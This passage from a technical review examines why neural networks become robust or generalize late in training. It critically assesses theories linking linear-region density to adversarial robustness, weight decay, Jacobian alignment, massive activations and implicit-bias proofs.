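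Qin and colleagues' result therefore doesn't carry over to linear regions. Their networks also had no linear regions in the exact sense, because they used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

Their experiments do show that an attack measures robustness more reliably when the loss is nearly linear. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, γ was around 10 when the training attack took one or two steps and around 0.1 when it took four or more. Short training attacks thus left a very irregular loss, which can keep gradient-based attacks from finding adversarial examples. In one comparison, switching to the strongest test attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 55.26% to 49.79%, but lowered that of a network trained with the linearity penalty only from 54.95% to 52.81%.

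*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) later found, using 10,000 ImageNet images, that linearity and small gradients tend to occur together. Adversarial training reduced a related measure of nonlinearity by a factor of about 100 compared with ordinary training, and a penalty on the size of the gradient had a similar effect. A correlation between local linearity and robustness therefore can't show whether it is the linearity or the small gradients that protect the network.

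### Linking region density to slope

Patel and Montúfar offer a more careful argument, which runs from their smoothed density to the slope of the network and from there to robustness. They define the *total variation* (TV) as the average slope of the network $N$ at the data:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla N(x)\|\right].$$

The average covers both the data and the noise in the biases. Their Theorem 7 connects it to LC:

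$$\mathrm{TV}\cdot\frac{L\,c_\eta}{\max_l C_l}-\xi_\eta-B\,C_{\text{grad}}\,C_{\text{bias}}\le\mathrm{LC}.$$

$L$ is the number of layers, and $C_l$ is the Lipschitz constant of everything after layer $l$, meaning the largest factor by which that part of the network can magnify a change in its input. The constant $c_\eta$ is the lowest value of the bias noise's probability density within a distance η of its center, and $\xi_\eta$ corrects for neurons that are further than η from switching. The last term covers neurons that cannot affect the output and is close to zero in practice.

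The proof starts from the fact that the slope of the network is at most $C_l$ times the summed slopes of the neurons in layer $l$. Adding this up over the layers bounds TV by the total slope of all neurons. The smoothed density is nearly the same total, but weights each neuron by how likely the noise is to put its boundary at the input. Replacing these weights by $c_\eta$ gives the theorem. A low LC therefore forces the average slope to be low, provided the later layers do not magnify changes too much and the corrections are small.

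Both conditions can fail. Suppose a single neuron has output $\operatorname{ReLU}(x+1)$, an input of 1 and bias noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The pre-activation is 2, so the neuron is 20 standard deviations from switching. The smoothed density is therefore practically zero, but the slope is 1. Theorem 7 permits this because the correction cancels the TV term unless η is greater than 2, in which case $c_\eta$ is practically zero. Since the theorem allows a point to lie deep inside a steep linear region, it does not rule out the linear-classifier problem.

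In experiments with standard initial weights, TV could rise late in training while LC fell. Patel and Montúfar estimated the largest of the Lipschitz constants $C_l$ from the weight matrices and found that it had grown. TV divided by this estimate did fall along with LC, so the theorem still held. But adversarial accuracy also improved late at this initialization, and where the average slope did not fall, something else must explain the improvement. The margins may have grown faster than the slope, and computing $d_D$ at successive checkpoints would test this. Patel and Montúfar write that their result "may not fully explain" how TV and LC are related during training.

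The step from slope to robustness is their Proposition 6, which applies to networks with one input. Let $\bar{x}$ be a point whose output exceeds a margin $m>0$, and let $c_\varepsilon$ be the lowest density of the data within ε of $\bar{x}$. If

$$\mathrm{TV}\le c_\varepsilon\,m,$$

there is no adversarial example within ε. To change the class, the output would have to fall by more than $m$ somewhere in that interval. The data density there is at least $c_\varepsilon$, so this fall alone would contribute more than $c_\varepsilon m$ to TV.

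The two-neuron network shows that TV and robustness can be only loosely connected, even in one dimension. Suppose the data have a density of 0.49 between −1.5 and −0.5 and between 0.5 and 1.5, and 0.02 in the gap. As $w$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the steep part of the function moves into the gap, so TV falls from 0.46 to 0.04 if we ignore the noise. The decision boundary does not move, and the proposition guarantees that the point 1 is robust for ε = 0.4 even at $w = 0.9$. If the data were instead spread evenly from −2 to 2, TV would be 0.5 for both values of $w$ and the condition would fail, although the point would be just as robust.

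The proposition is difficult to extend to images. On a line, an attacker has to pass through every point on the way to the decision boundary. In thousands of dimensions there are many paths, and one of them may cross a narrow region that contains almost no data and where the network's output changes sharply. Such a region barely affects the average slope, but an attacker can search for it.

### The scale of the probe and the scale of the attack

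For the argument from region size to hold, the region must also be as large as the attack. An attack with ε = 0.03 on CIFAR-10 can move an image by up to 1.66, thousands of times the reach of the probe. Even the very weak attack that Fahradyan and colleagues ran on their ResNet18 can move an image by 0.14, which is 140 times the 0.001 radius of that network's probe.

On MNIST, an attacker with ε = 0.03 can reach boundaries of a typical orientation up to about 0.67 away. If the nearest boundary starts at the distance that Hanin and Rolnick's range implies for a network with 600 neurons, that distance would have to grow several hundredfold before the region could contain every perturbation the attacker could make. A fall in the crossing count does not establish that the boundary has moved that far.

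Repeating the count with larger probes helps only a little. The late fall in the count usually appears at several radii, but on CIFAR-10 even the largest radius with low distortion, 0.014, gives a reach of only about 0.0006. Detecting the boundaries that an attacker can reach at ε = 0.03 would require a probe with a radius of about 33, whose corners would lie far outside the range of valid images. In the shallowest MNIST network, only the coarser probe showed the fall, and Humayun and colleagues conclude from this that some regions close to the training images remained.

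Exact region sizes would be stronger evidence, but a region can look far wider in SplineCam's slices than it is. Computing $d_B$ at each image would give the region's size in the same units as ε. One could also count the region boundaries on the line from an image to its adversarial example. If large regions explain delayed robustness, $d_B$ should be close to or above ε for the images that become robust.

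The crossing counts of trained transformers suggest that this is not generally the case. Fahradyan and colleagues interpret a low LC as a sign that an input's neighborhood lies inside larger affine regions. Yet at the end of training, an average of 48 neurons still changed sign across the probe in their ViT Tiny, 12 in their GPT model and 2,483 in Pythia 160M. The count is only a rough proxy in transformers, but it would be zero if the neighborhood lay inside a single region. Any robustness these models had gained came with many region boundaries still close to the data.

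Fahradyan and colleagues also changed LC directly by setting a few unusually large activations inside trained networks to zero. In the GPT model, removing the four largest raised LC from 11.65 to 43.09, and the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 59.38% to 1.95%. Removing four random activations had little effect on either figure. The effect was smaller in the ViT Tiny, where LC rose from 47.55 to 61.97 and the share of surviving predictions fell from 39.84% to 21.88%.

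This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it changed more than the regions. The GPT model's accuracy without any attack fell from 63.48% to 25.98%, so its margins had probably shrunk too, which alone would make its predictions easier to change. Fahradyan and colleagues claim that the large activations cause region migration, but say only that robustness occurs alongside it.

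## Proposed causes of the late change

Nobody has explained why region boundaries move away from the data so late in training. Humayun and colleagues could explain only where the region boundaries should end up. A classifier's output has to change sharply at the decision boundary and can stay nearly flat elsewhere, so a piecewise-linear function approximates it best with most of its pieces near the decision boundary. This is true from the first step of training, so it doesn't explain the delay. They wrote that they did not understand why the region boundaries first gather around the data and later move away.

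Researchers have since proposed three causes: a late change in the size of the weights and in the features they encode, Jacobians that line up with the training images, and a few very large activations. Each has some experimental support but requires conditions that many of the 2024 networks did not meet.

### From lazy training to feature learning

A network trains *lazily* when its weights move so little that each neuron keeps responding to nearly the same patterns as at the start. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features. In *rich* training, also called feature learning, the neurons start responding to new patterns.

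Large initial weights make training lazy, meaning that the weights change little relative to their initial size. Suppose the output is the product of two weights, $vw$, and training has to raise it by 1. If both weights start at 1, they have to grow to about 1.41, an increase of 41%. If both start at 9, they only have to grow to about 9.06, an increase of less than 1%.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2024) that generalization is delayed when a network first fits its training data lazily, barely changing initial features that suit the task poorly, and learns better features only later. They controlled how lazy training was by scaling the network's output. They obtained grokking without weight decay, so shrinking weights can't be the only cause.

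In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) proved that networks with large initial weights and slight weight decay undergo a late, sharp transition. The delay is about $(\ln\alpha)/\lambda$, where α is the factor by which the initial weights exceed their usual size and λ is the strength of the weight decay. This matches the formula Liu and colleagues proposed for MNIST. The proof requires a smooth network, and a ReLU network is not smooth at its region boundaries, so Patel and Montúfar use the result only as a heuristic.

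Their Proposition 14 connects lazy training to linear regions. In a network with one hidden layer, if the parameter vector stays within a distance ε of its starting value, the smoothed density changes by at most a constant times ε. The region boundaries therefore barely move during lazy training and can move substantially only once feature learning begins, which would explain a delay.

The measured curves do not fit this explanation well. If lazy training lasted until the late phase, LC should stay nearly constant until then, but it first rises to a peak. It rises even in networks with enlarged initial weights, where training should be laziest. The explanation also fits delayed robustness less well, because delayed robustness occurs with ordinary initial weights. Most of the 2024 networks also had no weight decay, and with λ = 0 the formula above gives an infinite delay.

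Patel and Montúfar looked for signs of feature learning in a perceptron with one hidden layer of 5,000 neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST images. They drew two-dimensional maps of the neurons' weight vectors at step 494, before the late fall in LC, and at step 1,000,000. The later map shows more intricate clusters, which suggests that groups of neurons had learned related features. But the maps are too far apart in training to show whether the clusters formed during the fall in LC.

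### How small weights and low rank limit region density

The transition to feature learning may explain when boundaries start to move, but not why they become sparser near the data. Patel and Montúfar offer two reasons for this decrease, both based on their smoothed density.

The first is the size of the weights. Within a linear region, the gradient of a neuron in layer $l$ is a row of the product of the first $l$ weight matrices, with the inactive neurons removed. If $\|W\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $\|\theta\|$ is the same quantity for all the network's parameters together, then

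$$\|\nabla z_i\|\le\|W_l\|\cdots\|W_1\|\le\left(\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{l}\right)^{l/2}.$$

The second inequality holds because a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. The smoothed density is at most a constant times the sum of all these gradients, so small weights limit it. This limit tightens quickly with depth, since halving every weight divides the limit for a fourth-layer neuron by 16.

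Patel and Montúfar's Proposition 8 replaces the size of the actual weights with the *representation cost* $R$, the smallest weight norm with which the network could compute the same function. The bound then has the form

$$\mathrm{LC}\le K\,R^L,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $K$ depends on the architecture and the noise. This step fails in general. The earlier rescaling example is a counterexample, because the smoothed density at the neuron's boundary rose tenfold while the function, and therefore $R$, stayed the same. The bound is sound for the norm of the actual weights, or for a network that already computes its function with the smallest possible weights.

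Their informal Corollary 10 uses the actual weights and relates LC to weight decay. Lyu and colleagues found that $\|\theta\|^L$ is proportional to $\log(1/\lambda)$ in the rich phase. Larger weights lower the loss exponentially, but weight decay penalizes them, and the two effects balance when the loss is roughly as small as λ. If this proportionality also holds for ReLU networks, LC is at most a constant times $\log(1/\lambda)$. Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 would then reduce this limit to a third of its value.

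The bound becomes infinite as λ approaches zero, so the corollary does not explain why LC would fall in networks trained without weight decay. With cross-entropy, such a network can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its weights, which loosens the bound. The 2024 CIFAR-10 networks were trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay, yet their crossing counts still fell.

The second reason is rank. Patel and Montúfar define the *local rank* of a layer as the average number of independent directions in which its pre-activations respond to small changes of the input. To ignore very weak responses, they count only the singular values of the layer's Jacobian that are at least ε. These singular values measure how strongly the layer stretches each direction. Their Theorem 5 states that

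$$\frac{\mathrm{LC}}{n_0\,C_{\text{bias}}}\le\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sqrt{C_{\text{grad}}^2\,\mathrm{LR}_l^{\varepsilon}+\varepsilon^2 n_l}.$$

Here $n_0$ is the number of inputs, $n_l$ is the width of layer $l$, $\mathrm{LR}_l^{\varepsilon}$ is its local rank, $C_{\text{grad}}$ is the largest gradient of any neuron, and $C_{\text{bias}}$ is the highest value of the bias noise's probability density. A layer that discards most input directions lowers the bound on LC. If ε is negligible and the local rank falls from 100 to 4 in every layer, the bound falls to a fifth of its original value.

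One experiment used four-layer perceptrons trained to map random vectors with 100 coordinates to correlated vectors with two. Over six runs, each with a different correlation pattern, the local rank and LC both fell sharply late in training. The correlation between them was 0.852 in the second layer, 0.957 in the third and 0.985 in the fourth. Because both fell late, they would correlate strongly whether or not one caused the other. The task was also regression, so there was no decision boundary for the region boundaries to move towards.

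On MNIST, the local rank fell at roughly the same time as the second descent in LC and the rise in adversarial accuracy. But Patel and Montúfar report that local rank can behave in much more complex ways on data other than the random vectors. A low LC also does not require a low rank, because a linear network that passes on all 784 pixel values has full rank and no region boundaries.

Patel and Montúfar also bound LC for the smallest weights that classify every training example with a fixed margin. Nobody has shown that ordinary training finds these weights, and Patel and Montúfar describe the training dynamics of LC as an open problem.

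### Conflicting results on weight decay

If shrinking weights caused the late fall in LC, stronger weight decay should make it happen earlier. Patel and Montúfar found this on MNIST, where LC also ended lower with stronger weight decay. Across runs, the limit from Corollary 10 accounted for about 70% of the variation in final LC ($R^2=0.6972$).

Humayun and colleagues describe the effect of weight decay in three different ways. Their summary table reports the delay in the MNIST perceptron mentioned earlier, and their main text reports the mixed effect in a CNN on CIFAR-10. Their appendix reports that increasing weight decay in such a CNN delayed or removed the second descent, and that strong weight decay also shortened the ascent and lowered its peak. All three passages cite the same figure, whose caption describes an MNIST perceptron, so it is unclear which network some of these results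 come from.

The conflict may come partly from the two definitions of LC, because smaller weights alone can lower the smoothed density but not the crossing count. The lower LC that Patel and Montúfar measured may therefore be partly due to smaller weights rather than to boundaries moving further from the data.

The amount of weight decay may also matter. Strong weight decay limits how much density rises during the ascent, so there is less to lose later. A weak second descent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that boundaries remain dense near the data. But this can't explain why the timing changed in opposite directions. Measuring both kinds of LC in the same runs, over the same range of λ and with several random seeds, would show whether the disagreement is real.

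So far, the weight-decay results are poor evidence that shrinking weights generally cause region migration. Shrinking weights may still play a more limited role in networks that start with very large weights, where weight decay controls how long lazy training lasts.

### Jacobian alignment

Walker and colleagues conclude that grokking, in which they include delayed robustness, is caused by the alignment of the network's Jacobian with its training data. A network is *Jacobian-aligned* at an input $x$ if every row of the Jacobian there is a multiple of $x$:

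$$J_x=c\,x^\top,$$

where $c$ contains one number per class. In an image classifier, each row has one entry per pixel and can be displayed as an image. In an aligned network, every row looks like the input itself, possibly with its brightness inverted.

Their Theorem 2 states that a piecewise-linear network that minimizes its training loss is aligned at every training point, under two conditions. The size of the Jacobian must stay below a fixed limit, and the constant term of the affine function must be zero. The main idea follows from splitting one row $a$ of the Jacobian into a part along $x$ and a part $u$ at right angles to it:

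$$a=s\,x+u,\qquad a\cdot x=s\|x\|^2,\qquad \|a\|^2=s^2\|x\|^2+\|u\|^2.$$

With no constant term, the class score is $a\cdot x$, which does not depend on $u$. A nonzero $u$ uses up some of the Jacobian's permitted size without lowering the loss, so under that limit the loss is lowest when $u$ is zero.

For squared error, this argument works only if the size limit is tight. Suppose $x=(1,0)$, the correct score is 1 and $\|a\|^2$ may be as large as 4. The rows $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ both give a score of 1 and a loss of zero, but only the first is aligned. The formula in Walker and colleagues' proof assumes that the row uses the full permitted size, so it gives $(2,0)$, which has a score of 2 and a loss of 1. The Jacobian penalty they use in practice avoids this problem because it always decreases as $u$ gets smaller.

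The zero constant term matters more. If the constant could take any value, the network could store the correct scores in it and set the Jacobian to zero, making the output the same throughout the region. The earlier two-neuron example of region migration does this, with an output of 1 and a slope of zero at the training point $x=1$. Boundaries that leave the data can therefore produce flat regions, where the Jacobian is zero and there is nothing to align. Walker and colleagues mostly left biases out of their networks to keep the constant at zero, but ordinary networks have biases.

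The theorem also treats the affine function at each training point as a free choice, but all inputs in one linear region share the same Jacobian. That Jacobian can't be aligned with two images unless one is a multiple of the other, so perfect alignment would require region boundaries between almost all pairs of training images, including pairs of the same class. This conflicts with the idea that region boundaries move away from the data and gather only at the decision boundary, although partial alignment is compatible with that idea.

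### Why alignment might make a network robust

Theorem 3 explains why alignment should help against attacks. It assumes that the Jacobian has rank one, so that $J_x=c\,v^\top$ for some vector $v$, and again that the constant term is zero. The score of class $k$ is then $c_k\,(v\cdot x)$. As long as $v\cdot x$ is positive, the class with the largest $c_k$ wins. An attacker has to bring $v\cdot x$ down to zero, which requires a perturbation of length

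$$\frac{v\cdot x}{\|v\|}=\|x\|\cos(v,x).$$

The distance is largest when $v$ points in the same direction as $x$. For an image of length 9, which is typical of MNIST, a cosine similarity of 0.3 gives a distance of 2.7, and a similarity of 0.7 gives 6.3.

This result holds only for perturbations measured by Euclidean length. Most attacks on images limit the change to each pixel, which makes the distance $v\cdot x$ divided by the sum of the absolute entries of $v$. For $x=(0.8,0.6)$, the aligned choice $v=x$ gives 0.71, but $v=(1,0)$ gives 0.8. Alignment is therefore not optimal against the attacks used to measure delayed robustness. The theorem also describes only the affine function at $x$, so it gives no guarantee for perturbations that cross a region boundary.

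Some evidence supports the rank-one condition. In ReLU networks trained on MNIST with either weight decay or a penalty on the Jacobian, the largest singular value came to account for nearly all of the Jacobian. Walker and colleagues' conclusion that delayed robustness requires alignment depends on this tendency towards low rank, which they acknowledge needs a deeper explanation.

They also propose a reason for the delay, based on their synthetic task with 40,000 inputs. While the network fits its training data, the Jacobian grows and alignment stalls. Once the loss is low, weight decay starts to shrink the Jacobian, and the network becomes better aligned and more robust to noise. This explanation fits their experiment, but it relies on weight decay to shrink the Jacobian, so it again doesn't explain the 2024 CIFAR-10 networks.

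### The centroid as a cheap measure

Computing a full Jacobian takes about one backward pass per class. Walker and colleagues compute the sum of its rows, $\mu_x=J_x^\top\mathbf{1}$, which takes only one pass. They call this vector the *centroid* because, in the geometry of piecewise-linear networks, it is one of the parameters that determine a linear region's position. They measure alignment by the cosine similarity between $\mu_x$ and $x$. If the Jacobian is aligned, the centroid is a multiple of $x$.

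With cross-entropy, that multiple can be zero. In the optimal solution from Theorem 2 with ten classes, the row for the correct class is $a\,x$ and each of the other nine is $-\tfrac{a}{9}\,x$, so the rows sum to zero. The centroid's similarity to $x$ is then undefined, even though the Jacobian is perfectly aligned. In the solution for squared error, the rows for the wrong classes are zero, so they don't cancel the row for the correct class. Centroid alignment is therefore a more reliable proxy in networks trained with squared error, such as the one in the synthetic task.

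Walker and colleagues also connect the centroid to feature learning through the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. In lazy training, the kernel stays nearly constant. For a two-layer network with no biases and a single output, their Theorem 9 expresses the rate of change of $x\cdot\mu_x$ as a sum over the training examples, each weighted by the kernel and by the network's current error on that example. They infer that a change in $x\cdot\mu_x$ indicates that the kernel is changing.

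That inference does not follow. In such a network, $x\cdot\mu_x$ is the output $f(x)$, and training changes the output even when the kernel is constant. A rise in $x\cdot\mu_x$ alone therefore doesn't show whether a network is learning features, although the output and the kernel did change together in their MNIST experiment, which distinguished zeros from ones.

### Speeding up grokking with a Jacobian penalty

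GrokAlign, Walker and colleagues' training method, adds the average size of the Jacobian at the training points to the loss, multiplied by a small coefficient. They tested it on the standard MNIST grokking setup with enlarged initial weights and measured how long a network took to reach 85% test accuracy. Averaged over ten random initializations, the improvements over the usual training were:

| Loss | Reduction in steps | Reduction in running time |
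|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7.56 times | 6.31 times in the text, 6.41 in the table |
| Squared error | 1.69 times | 1.46 times |

The difference between the two running-time figures for cross-entropy is smaller than the spread between runs, so it hardly matters. Running time falls proportionally less than the number of steps because each step takes about 16–20% longer. Grokfast, a method that amplifies slowly changing gradients, reduced the number of steps by a factor of only 1.08 with squared error and did not help with cross-entropy.

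In the opposite experiment, Walker and colleagues added a term that kept the Jacobian large, and the network failed to generalize. Changing the size of the Jacobian in either direction thus had the effect they had predicted. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the Jacobian's size is a cause of delayed generalization in this setup.

The GrokAlign experiment is weaker evidence that alignment is the cause. A penalty on the Jacobian makes the network's output change more slowly near the training data, which could improve both generalization and robustness even without better alignment. Alignment did increase. With squared error, the highest similarity between a training image and a row of the Jacobian was 0.709 with GrokAlign and 0.272 without it. But the penalty changes the Jacobian's size and alignment together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An experiment that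 held the size of the Jacobian fixed and penalized only the part at right angles to the image could separate them.

The experiments also do not establish whether alignment explains the fall in region density. Walker and colleagues illustrate the link between alignment and region migration with two-dimensional slices around a few MNIST images, and these slices look flatter after generalization. Computing the crossing count with and without the penalty would show whether constraining the Jacobian also moves region boundaries away from the data.

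### Massive activations

Fahradyan and colleagues propose that massive activations cause region migration. These are coordinates of a hidden representation, usually fewer than ten, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Earlier work had described them in large language models. Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in vision transformers, a residual perceptron and a ResNet18, where they grew late in training as the crossing count fell.

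The mechanism follows from the distance between a representation $x$ and the boundary of a neuron in the next layer:

$$\operatorname{dist}=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|}.$$

Let $x_k$ be the massive activation, and let $x_{-k}$ and $w_{-k}$ be the other coordinates of the representation and the weights. Suppose the rest of the representation is shorter than $\eta|x_k|$ for some small η. The other coordinates can then cancel at most $\eta\|w_{-k}\||x_k|$ of the massive activation's contribution, and the bias can cancel at most $|b|$, so

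$$|w\cdot x+b|>\left(|w_k|-\eta\|w_{-k}\|\right)|x_k|-|b|.$$

If the bracket is positive, the representation is more than δ from the boundary whenever

$$|x_k|>\frac{\delta\|w\|+|b|}{|w_k|-\eta\|w_{-k}\|}.$$

A large enough activation can thus push the representation away from every boundary in the layer, provided that every neuron gives it enough weight.

That condition is hard to meet. If a neuron has 200 incoming weights of similar size, $|w_k|$ is about a fourteenth of $\|w\|$, so the massive activation has to be more than 14 times as large as the rest of the representation combined. A neuron whose weight on the massive activation is close to zero may stay close to switching however large the activation becomes. The crossing counts of the trained transformers show that many neurons stayed close. The mechanism may still lower the count by moving other neurons' boundaries away.

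Each layer can enlarge a perturbation, so distances inside the network also differ from distances in the input space. Theorem 3.2 extends the result to a whole network by allowing the perturbation to grow by a factor of $1+\alpha$ per layer, where α is the largest norm of any weight matrix. With α = 1, a perturbation could grow by a factor of 2,048 before the twelfth layer, and the activation would have to be correspondingly larger. The theorem also assumes that the same coordinate dominates at every layer. It describes the effect of a massive activation but does not explain why such activations grow late in training.

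Residual connections carry massive activations from layer to layer. When Fahradyan and colleagues removed these connections, the activations still appeared in early layers but mostly did not spread through the network. The perceptrons and CNNs in the 2024 experiments had no residual connections, but their region boundaries still migrated. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to be the general cause, though they may be important in transformers and ResNets.

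### What the zeroing test isolates

Fahradyan and colleagues use the zeroing test described earlier as evidence of causation. Removing the GPT model's largest activations raised LC and made its predictions much easier to change, but also more than halved its accuracy on unattacked inputs. Removing random activations had almost no effect.

The random controls show that the effect is specific to the large activations. But removing a typical activation is a much smaller intervention than removing one that is orders of magnitude larger, so the controls do not show that the change in regions caused the loss of robustness. Fahradyan and colleagues counted unchanged predictions because the damage to accuracy made adversarial accuracy hard to interpret. This avoids counting lost accuracy as lost robustness, but it doesn't correct for smaller margins.

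The results for all three models suggest that this damage matters:

| Model | LC after zeroing, relative to before | Relative loss of accuracy | Relative loss of unchanged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | 1.30 | 17% | 45% |
| Pythia 160M | 1.31 | 49% | 85% |
| GPT | 3.70 | 59% | 97% |

LC rose by about the same proportion in ViT Tiny and Pythia 160M, but Pythia's accuracy and the share of its predictions that stayed unchanged under attack fell far more. The loss of robustness thus followed the loss of ordinary accuracy more closely than the change in LC. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the attacks used on them are not directly comparable.

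Massive activations may also contribute to robustness through layer normalization, which divides a representation by the standard deviation of its coordinates. If one of 100 coordinates equals 100 and the rest are close to 1 or −1 in equal numbers, the standard deviation is about 10. Normalization then shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.1. If the large coordinate is set to zero, the standard deviation falls to about 1, and the ordinary coordinates reach the next layer ten times as large, along with any perturbation an attacker has added to them. Zeroing the large coordinate could therefore destroy robustness by amplifying the attack, even if region boundaries played no part.

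A gentler intervention would be more informative. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that replacing massive activations with their average values barely changed performance, while setting them to zero badly damaged it. An experiment could start from these averages and gradually reduce them. If LC rose and robustness fell while accuracy and margins were still intact, the case for region migration as the link would be much stronger.

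The test supports the narrower claim that massive activations keep the crossing count low in trained transformers. Fahradyan and colleagues also removed the dominant activation from the input to the last layer of a residual perceptron, and SplineCam showed that the region boundaries had become dense around the data again.

### Proofs that training leads to non-robust networks

All three proposed causes suggest that long training should make a network more robust, but several theorems suggest the opposite. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that training two-layer ReLU networks on a small number of nearly orthogonal examples leads to networks that small adversarial perturbations can fool, even though much more robust networks of the same kind also fit the data.

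A linear classifier shows the main idea. Suppose there are $m$ training examples in $d$ dimensions, all at right angles to one another and each of length $\sqrt d$, with labels $y_i$ of 1 or −1. The smallest weights that give every example a score equal to its label are

$$w=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i x_i,\qquad \|w\|=\sqrt{\frac md}.$$

Every example then lies $1/\|w\|=\sqrt{d/m}$ from the decision boundary. Examples of opposite classes are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a classifier that assigned each input the label of its nearest training example would tolerate perturbations of up to $\sqrt{d/2}$. With $m=400$ examples, this is about 14 times $\sqrt{d/m}$. The small weights leave the classifier vulnerable because they combine all the examples into one direction, and an attacker who moves along it exploits all of them at once.

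*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended this to networks that generalize. Its data form $k$ clusters with nearly orthogonal centers. Training produces a network that classifies new examples correctly but can be fooled by perturbations of length proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$, even though a network exists that withstands perturbations of length proportional to $\sqrt d$. The same tendency of training can thus produce both good generalization and poor robustness.

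These proofs rest on the same minimization problem as Patel and Montúfar's bound at the global minimum, which is to find the smallest weights that classify every training example with a fixed margin. Idealized training with losses such as cross-entropy moves towards such solutions. Small weights may therefore limit LC and still leave a network far less robust than it could be. The linear classifier above is an extreme case because it has no region boundaries.

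Later work shows that the result depends on the activation function and the training labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proved that replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version leads to a robust network on similar clustered data. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, traced the vulnerability to neurons that learn the average of several clusters. When the labels identified each example's cluster, the network learned the clusters separately and became more robust.

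The experiments on delayed robustness differ from these theoretical settings in several ways. Most used deeper networks, and Humayun and colleagues trained theirs with Adam for a finite time, whereas the proofs describe the limit of training with infinitely small steps. The MNIST perceptrons used squared error, which does not push the network towards ever larger margins. The biggest difference is in the data. MNIST images have no negative pixel values and share many bright pixels, so they are far from orthogonal. Even without these features, 1,000 images could not all be orthogonal in 784 dimensions.

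Walker and colleagues' synthetic task comes closer to the conditions of the proof by Vardi and colleagues. It uses a two-layer network and 400 examples in 40,000 dimensions, and any two examples overlap only slightly. But the proof requires the overlaps to stay small even when summed over all the examples, and here they sum to several hundred, compared with a squared length of about 102 for each example. The network can generalize because these small overlaps come mostly from the two useful coordinates.

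The theorems also use a different standard of robustness. Under this standard, a network is non-robust if it withstands only much smaller perturbations than the best possible network does, whereas delayed robustness is a rise from a very low level. On MNIST, an attack with ε = 0.03 has a length of at most 0.84, about 9% of a typical image's length. If each digit counted as one of ten clusters, the limit from Frei and colleagues would be roughly $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32%, of the image's length, ignoring unknown constants. A network could therefore become robust at ε = 0.03 late in training and still be non-robust by the theorems' standard.

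## Whether region density explains delayed generalization

Region migration accompanies delayed generalization in some networks, but delayed generalization can occur without it. Linear models, which have a single region throughout training, can generalize late, and so can a ReLU network whose region boundaries cannot move. Region migration may still contribute in deep networks, but nobody has tested this by changing the boundaries alone.

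### The two 2024 cases

Humayun and colleagues examined the MNIST perceptron, with its initial weights multiplied by eight, and a transformer trained on modular addition. Test accuracy rose late in both networks.

The perceptron shows no first descent in LC. The enlarged weights don't explain this directly, because they barely change the partition at the start of training. Multiplying every weight and bias by 8 leaves the first layer's boundaries exactly where they were. If $h$ is the first layer's original output, the second layer's pre-activation becomes

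$$8W_2\,(8h)+8b_2=64\left(W_2h+\tfrac{b_2}{8}\right),$$

so its boundaries move only because the bias counts for an eighth as much. The missing descent therefore probably comes from how such a network trains and not from where its boundaries start.

Humayun and colleagues do not say whether test accuracy in this run rose and fell periodically with boundary concentration and adversarial accuracy. If test accuracy stayed high while the region boundaries spread out again, generalization did not depend on keeping those boundaries near the decision boundary.

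In the transformer, they measured LC only in the fully connected layers, which use GeLU activations, and found that it fell while the network was generalizing. The link to test accuracy is weaker here than for images. Addition modulo $p$ has only $p^2$ possible inputs, and test accuracy depends only on the outputs at those points, but the probe has to sample the continuous embedding space between them. A fall in LC shows that the function has become smoother between the inputs, which can happen without changing any of the network's answers.

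### Whether the fall in LC comes first

Humayun and colleagues describe the order of events differently in different parts of their paper:

| Part of the paper | Order |
|---|---|
| Abstract | Grokking follows the change in the regions |
| List of contributions | Grokking always occurs during region migration |
| Discussion of LC as a progress measure | The second descent always precedes late generalization or robustness |
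| Caption for the four-layer MNIST perceptron | The second descent and the rise in robustness both begin at about step 10,000 |
| Caption for the transformer on modular addition | Region migration occurs during grokking |
| Caption for the Shakespeare language model | The second descent begins before test accuracy peaks and continues while robustness rises |

These statements are compatible if LC starts to fall first and accuracy rises while LC is still falling. Fahradyan and colleagues describe a similar order, in which robustness begins to rise during the second descent. But if two events both begin at "about step 10,000", either could have come first. The word "always" is also based on only two networks that generalized late, since the others generalized early and became robust late.

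The second descent can also occur without late generalization. In the MNIST perceptrons with ordinary initial weights, test accuracy had already peaked before LC began to rise. The perceptrons trained on random labels, which had nothing to generalize, also eventually went through a second descent. Region migration is therefore not sufficient for a late rise in test accuracy. Humayun and colleagues avoid part of this problem by claiming that the second descent precedes either late generalization or late robustness, but this makes the claim harder to refute.

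Even if LC reliably fell first, it might not be the cause. Suppose a network's score for the correct answer on a test example exceeds its score for the best wrong answer by

$$1-3e^{-t/10{,}000}$$

after $t$ steps, where the second term comes from memorized details that slowly fade. The answer becomes correct at about step 11,000. If LC is proportional to the memorized part, it starts falling at step 0 and is down 39% by step 5,000, when accuracy has not yet changed. LC would then give early warning of generalization without contributing to it, because accuracy changes only when the score crosses a threshold.

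Different experiments would be needed to show that LC predicts generalization, that both have a common cause, or that LC is itself the cause.

To show that LC predicts generalization, researchers would need to set a rule for deciding when LC and generalization each begin to change, save checkpoints often and repeat the run with many random seeds. They would then vary the length of the delay, for example by changing the number of training images. If LC is a useful predictor, it should still change first when the delay is much shorter or longer.

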